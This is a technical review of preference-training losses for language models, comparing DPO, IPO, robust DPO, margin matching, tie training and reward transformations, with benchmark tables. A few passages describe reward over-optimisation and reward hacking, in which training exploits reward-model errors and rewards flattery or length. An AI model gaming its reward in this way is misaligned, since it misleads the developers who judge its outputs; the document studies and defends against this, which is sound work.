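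When each pair has a single label, DPO lacks a finite optimum only if the model can satisfy all the labels at once. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, for example, the loss is lowest when all three gaps are zero. Language datasets rarely contain such cycles, because most responses appear in only one pair, and a large model can memorise each pair's label. In DPO's defence, Tang and colleagues point out that people almost never agree completely about responses, and that losses without a finite target are reasonably well behaved when people disagree.

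### How far training goes

DPO's infinite optimum has no effect on a run that stops early. The size of DPO's gradient with respect to a pair's gap g is proportional to σ(−βg). At β = 0.1, it falls to 76% of its initial value at a gap of 5 nats, 24% at 20 nats and about 1% at 50 nats. In a short run, the learning rate and the number of steps determine how large the gap gets, and it never gets near the range where the lack of a target is the main difference between DPO and a squared loss with a distant target.

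Preference training is usually short. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They planned five epochs for the two smaller models, but in most runs the validation loss was lowest after the first epoch.

At that point the models were far from DPO's optimum. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B, which other developers had trained with DPO and released, each had a ranking accuracy of 42% on the pairs with four raters. A model at DPO's optimum for those pairs would reach about 99% (the median over several values of β). Part of the shortfall may arise because the developers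 had not trained on these pairs, but Chen and colleagues found a similar failure to correct rankings on training data.

Longer runs do reach very wide gaps. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts. They compared logistic and squared loss, trying β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for each. Logistic loss did best at 0.1. Squared loss did about equally well at all three values, and they reported it at 0.5. At the end of training, the average gap was 73 nats with logistic loss and 4.7 nats with squared loss.

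The different values of β exaggerate this contrast. Logistic loss depends on the product of β and the gap, which was 7.3 here and would correspond to a gap of about 15 nats at β = 0.5. The squared loss also did not hold the model exactly at its target, which is 2 nats at β = 0.5. Even so, the run shows that training can go far past the point where a finite target would have stopped it.

Early stopping would prevent this, and Azar and colleagues acknowledge it as a remedy. They also suggest that reinforcement learning with a separate reward model is less affected, because developers usually leave the reward model underfitted. But early stopping is a crude substitute for a finite target because it applies to the whole dataset at once. By the time training has moved the hard pairs, the easy pairs have already developed wide gaps.

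### Whether a wide gap does harm

A gap that looks enormous for a whole response can be small for each token. Suppose both responses are 200 tokens long and the gap is 20 nats, or 0.1 nat per token. If training divides the change equally between the two responses and spreads it evenly over their tokens, a token that had a probability of 50% rises to 52.6% in the preferred response and falls to 47.6% in the rejected one, which a reader would hardly notice. The odds between the two exact responses have changed by a factor of 485 million, but the model is very unlikely to write either word for word.

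The change may not be spread evenly across tokens, however. If one response begins by agreeing to a request and the other by refusing, training can put most of the gap on the first few tokens. A change of twenty nats on one token would leave one of the two openings with almost no probability. The total gap can be the same whether it is spread out or concentrated, so it is a poor measure of harm unless one also knows where in the response it arises.

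Direct measurements of quality show that a model's answers can get worse as training proceeds. Chen and colleagues followed a Pythia 2.8B model through an epoch of DPO. At intervals, the model answered 500 prompts from the training set, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the reference model's to give a win rate. The win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first, but as the model's weights moved further from their starting point, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept improving. The loss on held-out data was still declining, so a developer who stopped at its lowest point would have stopped too late. This is a stronger objection to relying on early stopping than the fact that the loss has its optimum at infinity, although a developer could monitor the win rate instead.

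Agarwal and colleagues saw a sharper decline. They used Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the summaries with those of the initial model. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. With logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with squared loss it stayed near its peak. The log-probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell sharply under logistic loss (a pattern discussed in the section on refusal training) but only mildly under squared loss. A gap of 73 nats is more serious in a summary than in an essay because summaries are short. Over 40 tokens, it would average 1.8 nats per token.

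Their explanation is curvature, the rate at which the slope of a loss changes. Logistic loss is nearly flat at wide gaps. With β = 0.1, widening a gap from 73 to 83 nats changes it by only 0.0004. With squared loss and β = 0.5, overshooting the target by 10 nats costs 25. Two models can therefore have almost the same logistic loss and behave very differently. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on the KL divergence between the trained model and the best model for the loss:

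√(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + ½ × exp(R) × Cε/c

Here ε is how far the trained model's average loss exceeds the best possible, c is the curvature, C measures how poorly the dataset covers the responses the best model would write, and R is the largest gap. At the end of training, the estimated value of c was 0.00066 for logistic loss and 2 for squared loss.

The bound fits the results, but it is too loose to predict how badly DPO will do. With R at 73, exp(R) is about 5 × 10³¹, so the bound for logistic loss allows almost any outcome. The bound also compares each trained model with the optimum of its own loss, which may not be a good model. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the preference model behind squared loss, where the probability of winning rises linearly with the difference in reward, is less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

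Limiting the gap may also not be enough because the loss controls gaps only between responses in the dataset, while the KL divergence depends on responses that the model itself writes. Tang and colleagues tracked the KL divergence and a measure of the squared gaps while training summarisation models with squared loss. The two moved together when β was large, but less closely when β was small and the model moved quickly away from the reference model. Even where they moved together, the KL divergence rose from about 0.3 to 30 while the measure of squared gaps rose only from about 0.03 to 3. A small error in controlling the gaps can therefore allow a much larger drift in what the model writes.

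### Comparisons after tuning

If DPO's main defect were its lack of a finite target, bounded-target losses should still outperform it after developers have tuned each method. Tang and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, comparing all six GPO losses on summarisation. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth for quality. They trained with each loss for 20,000 steps at many values of β and two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, they compared the trained model's summaries with those of a fixed competitor.

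For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point, with peaks at similar heights and similar KL divergences. Losses without a finite target therefore did about as well at their best as losses with one, and a finite target did not generally prevent excessive training. The losses differed mainly in their best β, which was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. At large values of β, the two quadratic losses also kept the model closer to the reference model. In a separate evaluation, in which a prompted PaLM-2 model judged 2,000 summaries, the losses again had similar peaks.

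These results are consistent with the collapse that Agarwal and colleagues observed. Tang and colleagues compared the best checkpoints across many settings, whereas the collapse occurred after training with logistic loss had passed its best checkpoint. Together, the two findings suggest that a squared loss makes the timing of stopping less important but does little to improve the best attainable model.

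The results for chatbots are more mixed. Wu and colleagues trained models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families and measured how often a judge preferred their answers on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended instructions. The table gives the win rate in percent, adjusted for answer length because judges tend to favour long answers. For the second Llama column, a stronger reward model ranked the training responses.

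| Method | Finite target? | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, better labels | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 24.0 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 48.7 |
| DPO | no | 40.2 | 48.2 | 20.3 | 70.4 |
| IPO | yes | 35.9 | 40.6 | 22.3 | 62.6 |
| SLiC | yes | 26.9 | 33.9 | 24.1 | 65.1 |
| SimPO | no | 43.8 | 55.6 | 30.2 | 72.4 |
| RePO | yes | 46.7 | 57.7 | 30.4 | 73.6 |

IPO and SLiC beat DPO only on Mistral. RePO, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, has a finite target and came first in every column, but it differs from DPO in other ways too. It drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. If M is the resulting difference per token between the preferred and rejected responses, the loss is

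max(0, γ − M)

This is a hinge loss with a threshold of γ, built from the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. SimPO is a fairer comparison because it uses the same M, with the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−β(M − γ))). RePO's advantage over SimPO ranges from 0.2 to 2.9 points. As β grows, SimPO's updates approach RePO's, apart from an overall scale. Raising β makes the slope of SimPO's loss fall more abruptly beyond γ, and SimPO's win rate improved as Wu and colleagues raised β from 1 to 10.

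The best test of a finite target is to add one to DPO and change nothing else. Wu and colleagues did this with RePO++, a variant that keeps the logistic loss up to a gap of γ and flattens it beyond that. On Llama with the better labels, the win rate rose from 48.2% to 50.8%, and on Gemma from 70.4% to 71.8%. On Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended prompts, the gains were 2.0 and 6.9 points. Stopping at a finite gap seems to help, though some of the improvement may come from having an extra setting, γ, to tune.

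RePO also provides the clearest evidence about the size of the target. When Wu and colleagues raised γ from 0 towards 1, the average difference per token widened, while the win rate rose and then fell. In a 467-step run with γ = 0.4, 48% of the training pairs were past the threshold at step 200 and 58% at step 400. These pairs had stopped affecting the model, with no loss of quality. Lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.2 during training worked better than keeping it fixed.

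For two responses of 200 tokens, a threshold of 0.4 per token amounts to a difference of 80 nats, although some of that may exist before training because RePO does not subtract the reference model's probabilities. By comparison, squared loss in the GPO study worked best with a target of about 1 nat for a whole summary. With Agarwal and colleagues' T5 model, targets of 1, 2 and 10 nats gave similar results. The tasks, models and lengths differ too much to yield a general rule, so a developer who switches to a finite target still has to find its size by experiment.

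### When the target is too small

A finite target can also stop training before it has done its job. IPO moves the log-odds between two responses by 1/(2τ), starting from wherever the reference model left them:

final log-odds = reference log-odds + 1/(2τ)

Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 8 nats, and τ is 0.1. If IPO hits its target of 5 nats exactly, the loss is zero, but the trained model still favours the rejected response by 3 nats, or 20 to 1. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ), a model with zero IPO loss ranks the pair wrongly.

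DPO has no such barrier in principle, because its loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but in practice it may also fail to correct large errors. To correct a ranking that is wrong by c nats, training must bring the DPO loss for that pair below log(1 + exp(−βc)). With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.37 for an error of 8 nats, 0.13 for 20 nats and 0.007 for 50 nats. The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair, so correcting a large error requires training far beyond the usual stopping point.

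An uncorrected ranking isn't always a fault. Annotators tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens. If the preferred response is 30 tokens longer than the rejected one, at an average of 1 nat per token, the reference model will favour the rejected response by 30 nats even if it writes both equally well. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and they found that the pairs hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

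Where the ranking does matter, a single target works badly for some pairs. To correct an error of 8 nats, IPO needs a target above 8, or a τ below about 0.06. The same setting adds more than 8 nats to every other pair, including pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly by a wide margin and pairs on which annotators were nearly divided. Chen and colleagues suggest a target that depends on the reference model's log-odds for each pair, though there are other ways to vary it.

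## Setting the target for each preference pair

A single target suits few preference pairs. Suppose the responses in one pair differ only in one slightly better phrase, while in another pair the rejected response recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. IPO pulls both gaps towards the same value, 5 nats at τ = 0.1, which overstates the first preference and probably understates the second. Developers can set a separate target for each pair, but they then need to measure how strong each preference is, and any error in that measurement passes into the model.

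### Softened labels and corrected labels

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, keeps one target for all pairs but makes it finite. It applies label smoothing to preference pairs. If ε is the assumed chance that a label is wrong, the loss is

(1 − ε) × DPO loss with the label as given + ε × DPO loss with the label reversed

This is lowest when σ(βg) = 1 − ε, where g is the log-ratio gap, so

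target gap = log((1 − ε)/ε) / β

With β = 0.1, the target is 22 nats at ε = 0.1 and 13.9 nats at ε = 0.2. Reaching the 22-nat target multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 3.5 billion.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the same ε for a different purpose. Their loss, robust DPO, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε) × DPO loss as given − ε × DPO loss reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

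If labels flip at random with probability ε, the expected value of the robust DPO loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels. Conservative DPO treats every label as uncertain, whereas robust DPO is designed to recover what DPO would learn from clean data, which is an infinite gap if the clean labels all agree. The table gives the best gaps in nats when many annotators label the same pair, with ε and β both 0.1.

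| Share of labels favouring A | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 15.2 | infinite |
| 1 | infinite | 22.0 | infinite |

When a pair has only one label, robust DPO pushes harder than DPO at every gap g. DPO's push, σ(−βg), shrinks as the gap grows, and robust DPO adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to it. At ε = 0.4 the constant is 2, four times DPO's initial push of 0.5. Because the constant doesn't shrink, the loss falls without limit as the gap grows.

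Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped the labels on 40% of the 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. SLiC reached 0.90, DPO 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82, so a finite target gave little or no protection against wrong labels.

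This test suits robust DPO, because the flips were random and the experimenters had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards. Real noise mixes incorrect preferences with ambiguous ones. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise levels of 20–40% in preference data, but it counts both kinds as noise. If people really split 90 to 10 over a pair, robust DPO at ε = 0.1 treats the minority as mistaken and pushes the gap to infinity. Setting ε too high also pushes the gap to infinity on other pairs, whereas in conservative DPO it only makes the targets too small. Even with the right ε, Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound implies that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, or 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

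### Targets from ratings

Many datasets contain ratings as well as choices. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) turn the difference m between two responses' ratings into a target probability, σ(γm), and train with cross-entropy against it. The target gap is therefore γm/β. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ratings of 8 and 7 give a target probability of 62% and a gap of 5 nats, while ratings of 9 and 3 give 95% and 30 nats. The target gap is finite even when a pair has only one label, but an error of one rating point moves it by γ/β, which is 5 nats here.

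They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 10. They evaluated the model on MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10.

| Training | Target | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None after supervised fine-tuning | – | 6.84 |
| Margin matching | finite, varies by pair | 7.53 |
| DPO | none | 7.40 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 or 0.2 | finite, uniform | 7.12 |
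| DPO, only pairs with ratings more than 2 apart | none | 7.07 |
| IPO | finite, uniform | 6.50 |

Both methods with a uniform finite target did worse than DPO, so making the target finite was not enough to improve on it. Margin matching's lead over DPO is small for a benchmark of only 160 conversations. The lead was larger on a dataset of Reddit answers whose ratings came from users' votes, where DPO lowered the score to 6.49 and margin matching raised it to 7.23.

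Kim and colleagues also measured calibration, using σ(βg) as the model's predicted probability that people would prefer one response to another. On several existing preference datasets, the DPO model was overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, and margin matching had a much lower ECE. Accuracy on the same data rose from 58.3% to 67.7%, which may account for part of the improvement in calibration. The result concerns predictions of human choices, so a model could be well calibrated in this sense and still be overconfident in its answers to factual questions.

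Graded targets also made longer training less risky. In the third epoch, the DPO model's gaps on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-bench score fell. With margin matching, the gaps stayed moderate and the score improved.

### Targets from a reward model

Where ratings don't exist, a reward model can supply the differences. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train the language model with a squared loss:

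(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − βg)²

The target gap is the difference in reward divided by β. IPO is the special case in which every preferred response has a reward of 1 and every rejected response has a reward of 0. The loss needs no preference labels, so developers can use any number of unlabelled pairs. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible response, the best model for this loss is also the best for the reinforcement-learning objective with the same reward.

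The rewards are finite, but the reward model usually learns them with a logistic loss, which has no finite target when labels are unanimous. Distillation therefore moves the problem to the reward model's training, where it is easier to control. Developers can regularise the reward model or stop its training early without limiting how long they train the language model.

If a reward model is biased, the targets it sets will be biased too. To study this, Fisch and colleagues built training sets of 30,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. A separate reward model, which tended to favour longer summaries, provided the labels and judged the results. When shorter summaries won at least half the time, distillation beat both DPO and IPO. An ensemble of five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias, generally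 did best in this range. The trained language model often matched the ensemble member whose bias was opposite to that of the training data. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best.

The same experiment included DPO with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model. This method also has a finite optimum in a simplified analysis, but it showed no advantage over the distillation methods. As with margin matching, the benefit of distillation seems to come from the information in the targets rather than from their being finite, since IPO's targets were finite too.

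### Margins that shift the curve without bounding it

SimPO's γ shifts the logistic loss without giving it a finite target, and so does the "target margin" in offset DPO, which can vary with the difference in reward. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, write both losses in the form

−log σ(difference in reward − γ)

where the reward is computed from the language model's own probabilities. For offset DPO, the difference is βg. The table compares how hard three losses push to widen the gap at β = 0.1. The offset is γ = 2, and margin matching has a target of 20 nats. A negative number means that training narrows the gap.

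| Gap in nats | DPO | Offset DPO | Margin matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| 80 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | −0.12 |

When the gap reaches the supposed target of 20 nats, offset DPO's gradient with respect to the gap is still as large as DPO's at the start of training. A larger offset for strong preferences makes their gaps grow faster, but neither strong nor weak preferences have a finite target. If the offset is zero, the loss is ordinary DPO.

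Sun and colleagues adjust the offset during training according to the model's own gaps, giving larger offsets to pairs on which the model is already confident. On AlpacaEval 2, adding this to SimPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 54.3% to 55.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 33.3% to 39.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The method can reinforce errors, because once the model has memorised a wrong label, it is confident on that pair and the pair gets a larger offset.

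Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, goes in the opposite direction, strengthening weak preferences and softening strong ones. A reward model first estimates h, the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's. The DPO loss for the pair is then multiplied by

σ(c × h) / σ(h)

where c is above 1 for small differences and below 1 for large ones. Rho derives a best gap of c × h/β, but this requires both labels to occur at the frequencies that the reward model predicts. With one label per pair, multiplying the loss by a positive number cannot move its minimum, so the best gap remains infinite.

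The weights also make training almost ignore labels that contradict the reward model on close pairs. With c = 4 and a reward difference of 1, the weight is 1.34 if the label agrees with the reward model and 0.07 if it disagrees. If the reward model is wrong, training effectively discards correct labels. For a strong preference, with h = 8 and c = 0.5, the weight is 0.98, which has almost no softening effect.

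In Rho's tests on Reddit summaries with Qwen 2.5 7B, the method's net win rate (wins minus losses) was 31 to 35 points against DPO and 65 to 68 against IPO. Strengthening weak preferences accounted for most of the gain. Rho did not measure calibration. These results are compatible with those for margin matching, because a model can win by choosing the better summary even if its probabilities exaggerate the difference.

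### Ties as pairs with a target of zero

Developers can give a pair a finite target without changing the loss at all. If two responses are equally good, they add the pair to the training set twice, once with each label. The DPO loss for the two copies is

−log σ(βg) − log σ(−βg)

which is lowest at g = 0. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, use such pairs to make models rely less on spurious features, such as length or flattery, which go along with quality in the training data but do not contribute to it.

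They prove that a linear model trained with DPO generally gives some weight to spurious features, even with unlimited data and no wrong labels. The proof assumes that gaps stay small, where DPO behaves much like a squared loss with the same target for every pair. A small example shows how a uniform target can cause the problem. Suppose the better response leads by 1 point of quality in half the pairs and by 3 points in the rest. In both groups, the better response is one unit longer 80% of the time and one unit shorter 20% of the time. If a linear model must fit a target of 1 on every pair, its best weights are 0.36 on quality and 0.17 on length. Quality alone gives too low a score on the pairs with a 1-point lead, and length helps make up the shortfall. The best weight on length would be zero if the quality lead were the same in every pair, or if the target were proportional to that lead.

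Adding one tie for every ordinary pair, where the tied responses differ by one unit of length, lowers the weight on length to 0.07 and raises the weight on quality to 0.38. This happens because the logistic loss is convex. If length adds 2 to βg on a tied pair, the label favouring the longer response raises its score with a gradient of size 0.12, while the opposite label lowers it with a gradient of size 0.88. The two gradients cancel only when length has no effect.

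Thornley and colleagues tested this on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which chose between two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the better choice. Details such as the street number and the size of the lobby were irrelevant, but in training they had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's value. The table gives the model's accuracy on tests that kept, removed or reversed this correlation.

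| Training data | Kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, similar irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, very different irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties also had more training data, but the difference between the two kinds of tie suggests that the extra data does not explain the whole gain. In a separate test on a small neural network, accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the number of ordinary preferences rose from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy rose to about 70% once the training set reached 32,000 pairs.

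Ties can reduce a model's reliance on features that developers have not identified, provided some tied pairs differ in those features. Developers could instead build pairs in which the better response is, for example, less flattering, but this works only for known features. Too many such pairs could also make the model averse to the feature, whereas the loss on ties is lowest when the model gives the feature zero weight.

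Thornley and colleagues also allow each tie to appear once with a random label. Large models could memorise these labels and widen the gap without limit, so including both labels is safer. If annotators like flattery, they may also judge a flattering response equal to a less flattering one that is really better, and training on that tie would preserve their bias. The evidence so far comes from synthetic data and small models. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) extends the method by choosing, under a limited training budget, the ties that most affect reliance on spurious features.

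Another approach gives ties their own probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) does this with two older statistical models of paired comparisons. In one, the Rao-Kupper model, a tie is most likely when the rewards are equal, so tied pairs again have a target of zero. The probability of a win is σ(difference in reward − α), the same shifted logistic curve as before, so clear preferences still have no finite target.

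### Measuring how strong a preference is

If the aim is to predict how people will choose, annotator disagreement is the most direct source for the target, because the share of votes estimates the probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. However, collecting several votes per pair is expensive, and the estimate is imprecise. With ten annotators and a true share of 80%, the standard error is 13 percentage points, and all ten will agree about 11% of the time. Agreement also does not measure how strongly people prefer an answer. Everyone may prefer an answer with one fewer typo, while a political essay may divide readers who all feel strongly. A target based on votes would treat the preference about the typo as the stronger one.

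Ratings directly measure how much better one answer is than another, but people use rating scales inconsistently. If two annotators agree that one answer is slightly better, one might score the answers 9 and 8 and the other 7 and 4. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, therefore ask which of two preferences is stronger. Their loss uses the model's current gap on the weaker pair as an offset for the stronger pair, so it needs no numerical scale but also sets no finite target.

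They trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback and measured how well the model's gaps correlated with the differences in ratings. For the first four rows below, they chose pairs of preferences at random where the method needed them. For the last row, they gave every preference equal representation. Accuracy is the share of test pairs the model ranked correctly, and win rate is length-adjusted on AlpacaEval 2.

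| Offset | Correlation | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 0.29 | 71.2% | 11.7% |
| Fixed at 1 | 0.29 | 71.2% | 11.7% |
| Difference in ratings | 0.34 | 71.9% | 12.4% |
| Comparisons of preferences, random | 0.36 | 71.1% | 14.2% |
| Comparisons of preferences, equal representation | 0.24 | 80.0% | 12.3% |

The model reproduced the differences in ratings poorly even when its offset was the exact difference, as expected when the loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows past the offset. The comparisons in this test came from the same ratings, so the test does not show that people compare preferences more reliably than they rate responses. When GPT-4.1-mini made the comparisons for a sample of 5,000 preferences, the win rate was 12.4%, against 11.8% with rating differences and 8.9% with DPO.

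Once a reward model exists, its scores are the easiest targets to obtain, and they pool evidence from many similar pairs. However, the model's biases affect every target, as the experiments with summary length illustrate. Among sources of finite targets, ratings currently have the best direct support, which comes from margin matching. Vote shares are closer to what calibration requires, but none of these experiments used them as targets.

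Errors do most damage where a response appears in few comparisons. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct a case with three possible responses in which a poor one wins a rare comparison by luck. They prove that DPO, IPO and SimPO can all follow the misleading label, with at least a 10% chance of ending more than 0.15 below the best achievable average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. This holds for any dataset size and any strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For this case, they propose a training objective that guards against errors in the estimated rewards of rarely compared responses. For the opposite case, in which a good response loses a rare comparison by luck, they change the labels during training so that updates from untrustworthy pairs shrink towards zero. Together, the two techniques improved on DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval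 2, but this result does not isolate the effect of changing the labels.

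## Limits on reward in reinforcement learning

Unlike DPO and IPO, reinforcement learning uses an explicit reward, so developers have another way to limit training. A cap limits the reward for any one response. A finite target is a set of response probabilities at which the training objective is highest. A stopping rule removes the pressure for more reward once the average reward reaches a threshold. Each can exist without the others, and training with a capped reward can still push a response's probability towards 100%. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also treats bounded rewards, KL-divergence budgets and early-stopping signals as separate defences against over-optimisation, in which training exploits errors in the reward.

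### A reward of 0 or 1

An automatic checker often gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With these rewards, the best model under a KL penalty of weight β has exp(1/β) times the original odds of a correct answer, or about 22,000 times at β = 0.1.

| Reference model's accuracy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.995% | approaches 100% |
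| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% | approaches 100% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% | approaches 100% |

The KL penalty creates a finite target, and how extreme that target is depends on β and the reference model. The odds between two correct answers stay the same as in the reference model, which affects how diverse the trained model's answers are.

Without the penalty, no finite logits are optimal. If the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's by s, the average reward is σ(s), which rises towards 1 as s grows but never reaches it. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer: 0.25 at 50%, 0.01 at 99% and 0.0001 at 99.99%. Under gradient flow from s = 0,

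exp(s) − exp(−s) + 2s = t

so s eventually grows like log t, as it does under logistic loss. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves more generally that the gradient of the expected reward vanishes as a model comes to produce one kind of outcome almost every time. Training may then appear to have settled although the objective has no finite optimum. The gradient also vanishes when the model is almost always wrong. At 1% accuracy the slope is 0.01, whereas cross-entropy's is 0.99.

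Without a KL penalty, raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 10 doesn't change the optimal policy (the model's distribution over responses). With a penalty, it has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient β by ten. A cap on reward therefore limits the policy only when there is also a penalty. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy can differ by at most B/β between any two responses.

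A probability of 99.995% is overconfident only if the answer is wrong. This is a risk on new questions, because a reward for correctness alone gives the same score to a confident mistake as to a hesitant one. Rewards that also score stated confidence distinguish between the two.

### Underfitted reward models

A learned reward model usually has no cap on its rewards, so when all labels favour the same response in a pair, training pushes the difference in reward towards infinity, as it does the gap in DPO. Azar and colleagues argue that developers avoid this in practice because they regularise the reward model and leave it underfitted. Its moderate rewards then keep the language model close to the reference model, a protection that DPO lacks.

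The protection is largely accidental, because developers do not usually choose the difference in reward for each pair. Suppose all the labels for a pair agree, and training stops when the reward model gives the preferred response an 88% chance of being chosen, which is a difference in reward of 2. At β = 0.1, the language model's target gap is 20 nats. If longer training raises the prediction to 99.3%, the difference in reward rises to 5 and the target gap to 50 nats. The ranking is the same, but the language model moves as far as if β had fallen from 0.1 to 0.04. Cleaner labels can have a similar effect, because contradictory labels on similar pairs limit the difference in reward. A developer who trains a reward model for longer or removes contradictory labels may therefore need a larger β.

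Longer training also magnifies mistakes. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first two options but only one of the first and third. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the third option has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, continued training with cross-entropy raises its reward above the first option's without limit, and reinforcement learning then favours the third option.

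Early stopping protects against this. If all the rewards start equal, one gradient step changes each in proportion to the option's wins minus its losses. The first option would have about 460 more wins than losses and the third only 1 more, so the first would still rank highest. But one step may leave the rewards far from their true values.

To allow longer training, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao soften the labels during training. After each epoch, the new label is a weighted average of the old label and the reward model's prediction. In their language experiments the prediction had a weight of 70%, so a label of 100% with a prediction of 60% would become 72%. If a comparison is rare, its label softens before the reward has moved far, whereas for a common comparison the reward approaches its correct value first. Ordinary label smoothing is less selective because it softens every label equally. However,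 if labels for a pair conflict and training continues indefinitely, both responses end up with equal rewards under the paper's equations, so the method still depends on when training stops.

They tested it with reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss with softened labels kept falling. They then trained a small language model against the best checkpoint of each reward model. True reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the one trained on softened labels. Both reward models had the benefit of early stopping, so that alone doesn't explain the improvement.

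### Rewards that level off

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured how far developers can trust an imperfect reward. They used one fixed reward model in place of human judgement and trained a second, imperfect reward model on its labels. Optimising responses too far against the second model lowered their scores from the first. The main argument for limiting rewards is therefore that a very high score may reflect an error in the reward model rather than a better response.

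Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, responded by changing the reward r to

log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of a response that is already good enough. Far below r_ref, the new reward rises almost in step with the old one. Above r_ref, it flattens towards a ceiling of 0. Suppose response A beats the reference response 99% of the time and B beats it 99.9% of the time. With a KL penalty of 1, the raw reward multiplies the odds of B over A by 10, and the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01. The transformed reward has no lower limit, so it still strongly discourages very bad responses.

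For helpfulness, they set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the starting model's own responses to each prompt. The transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw reward at every KL divergence they compared. It also reduced two habits that the reward model favoured, answering in lists and telling users to consult a professional. The improvement depended on the choice of r_ref, since setting it to 0 for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward.

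The transformation also prevents one strength from compensating for a serious weakness. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good enough on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have the same sum. The transformed rewards favour the balanced response by a factor of 1.8, the ratio of the two responses' chances of being good enough on both.

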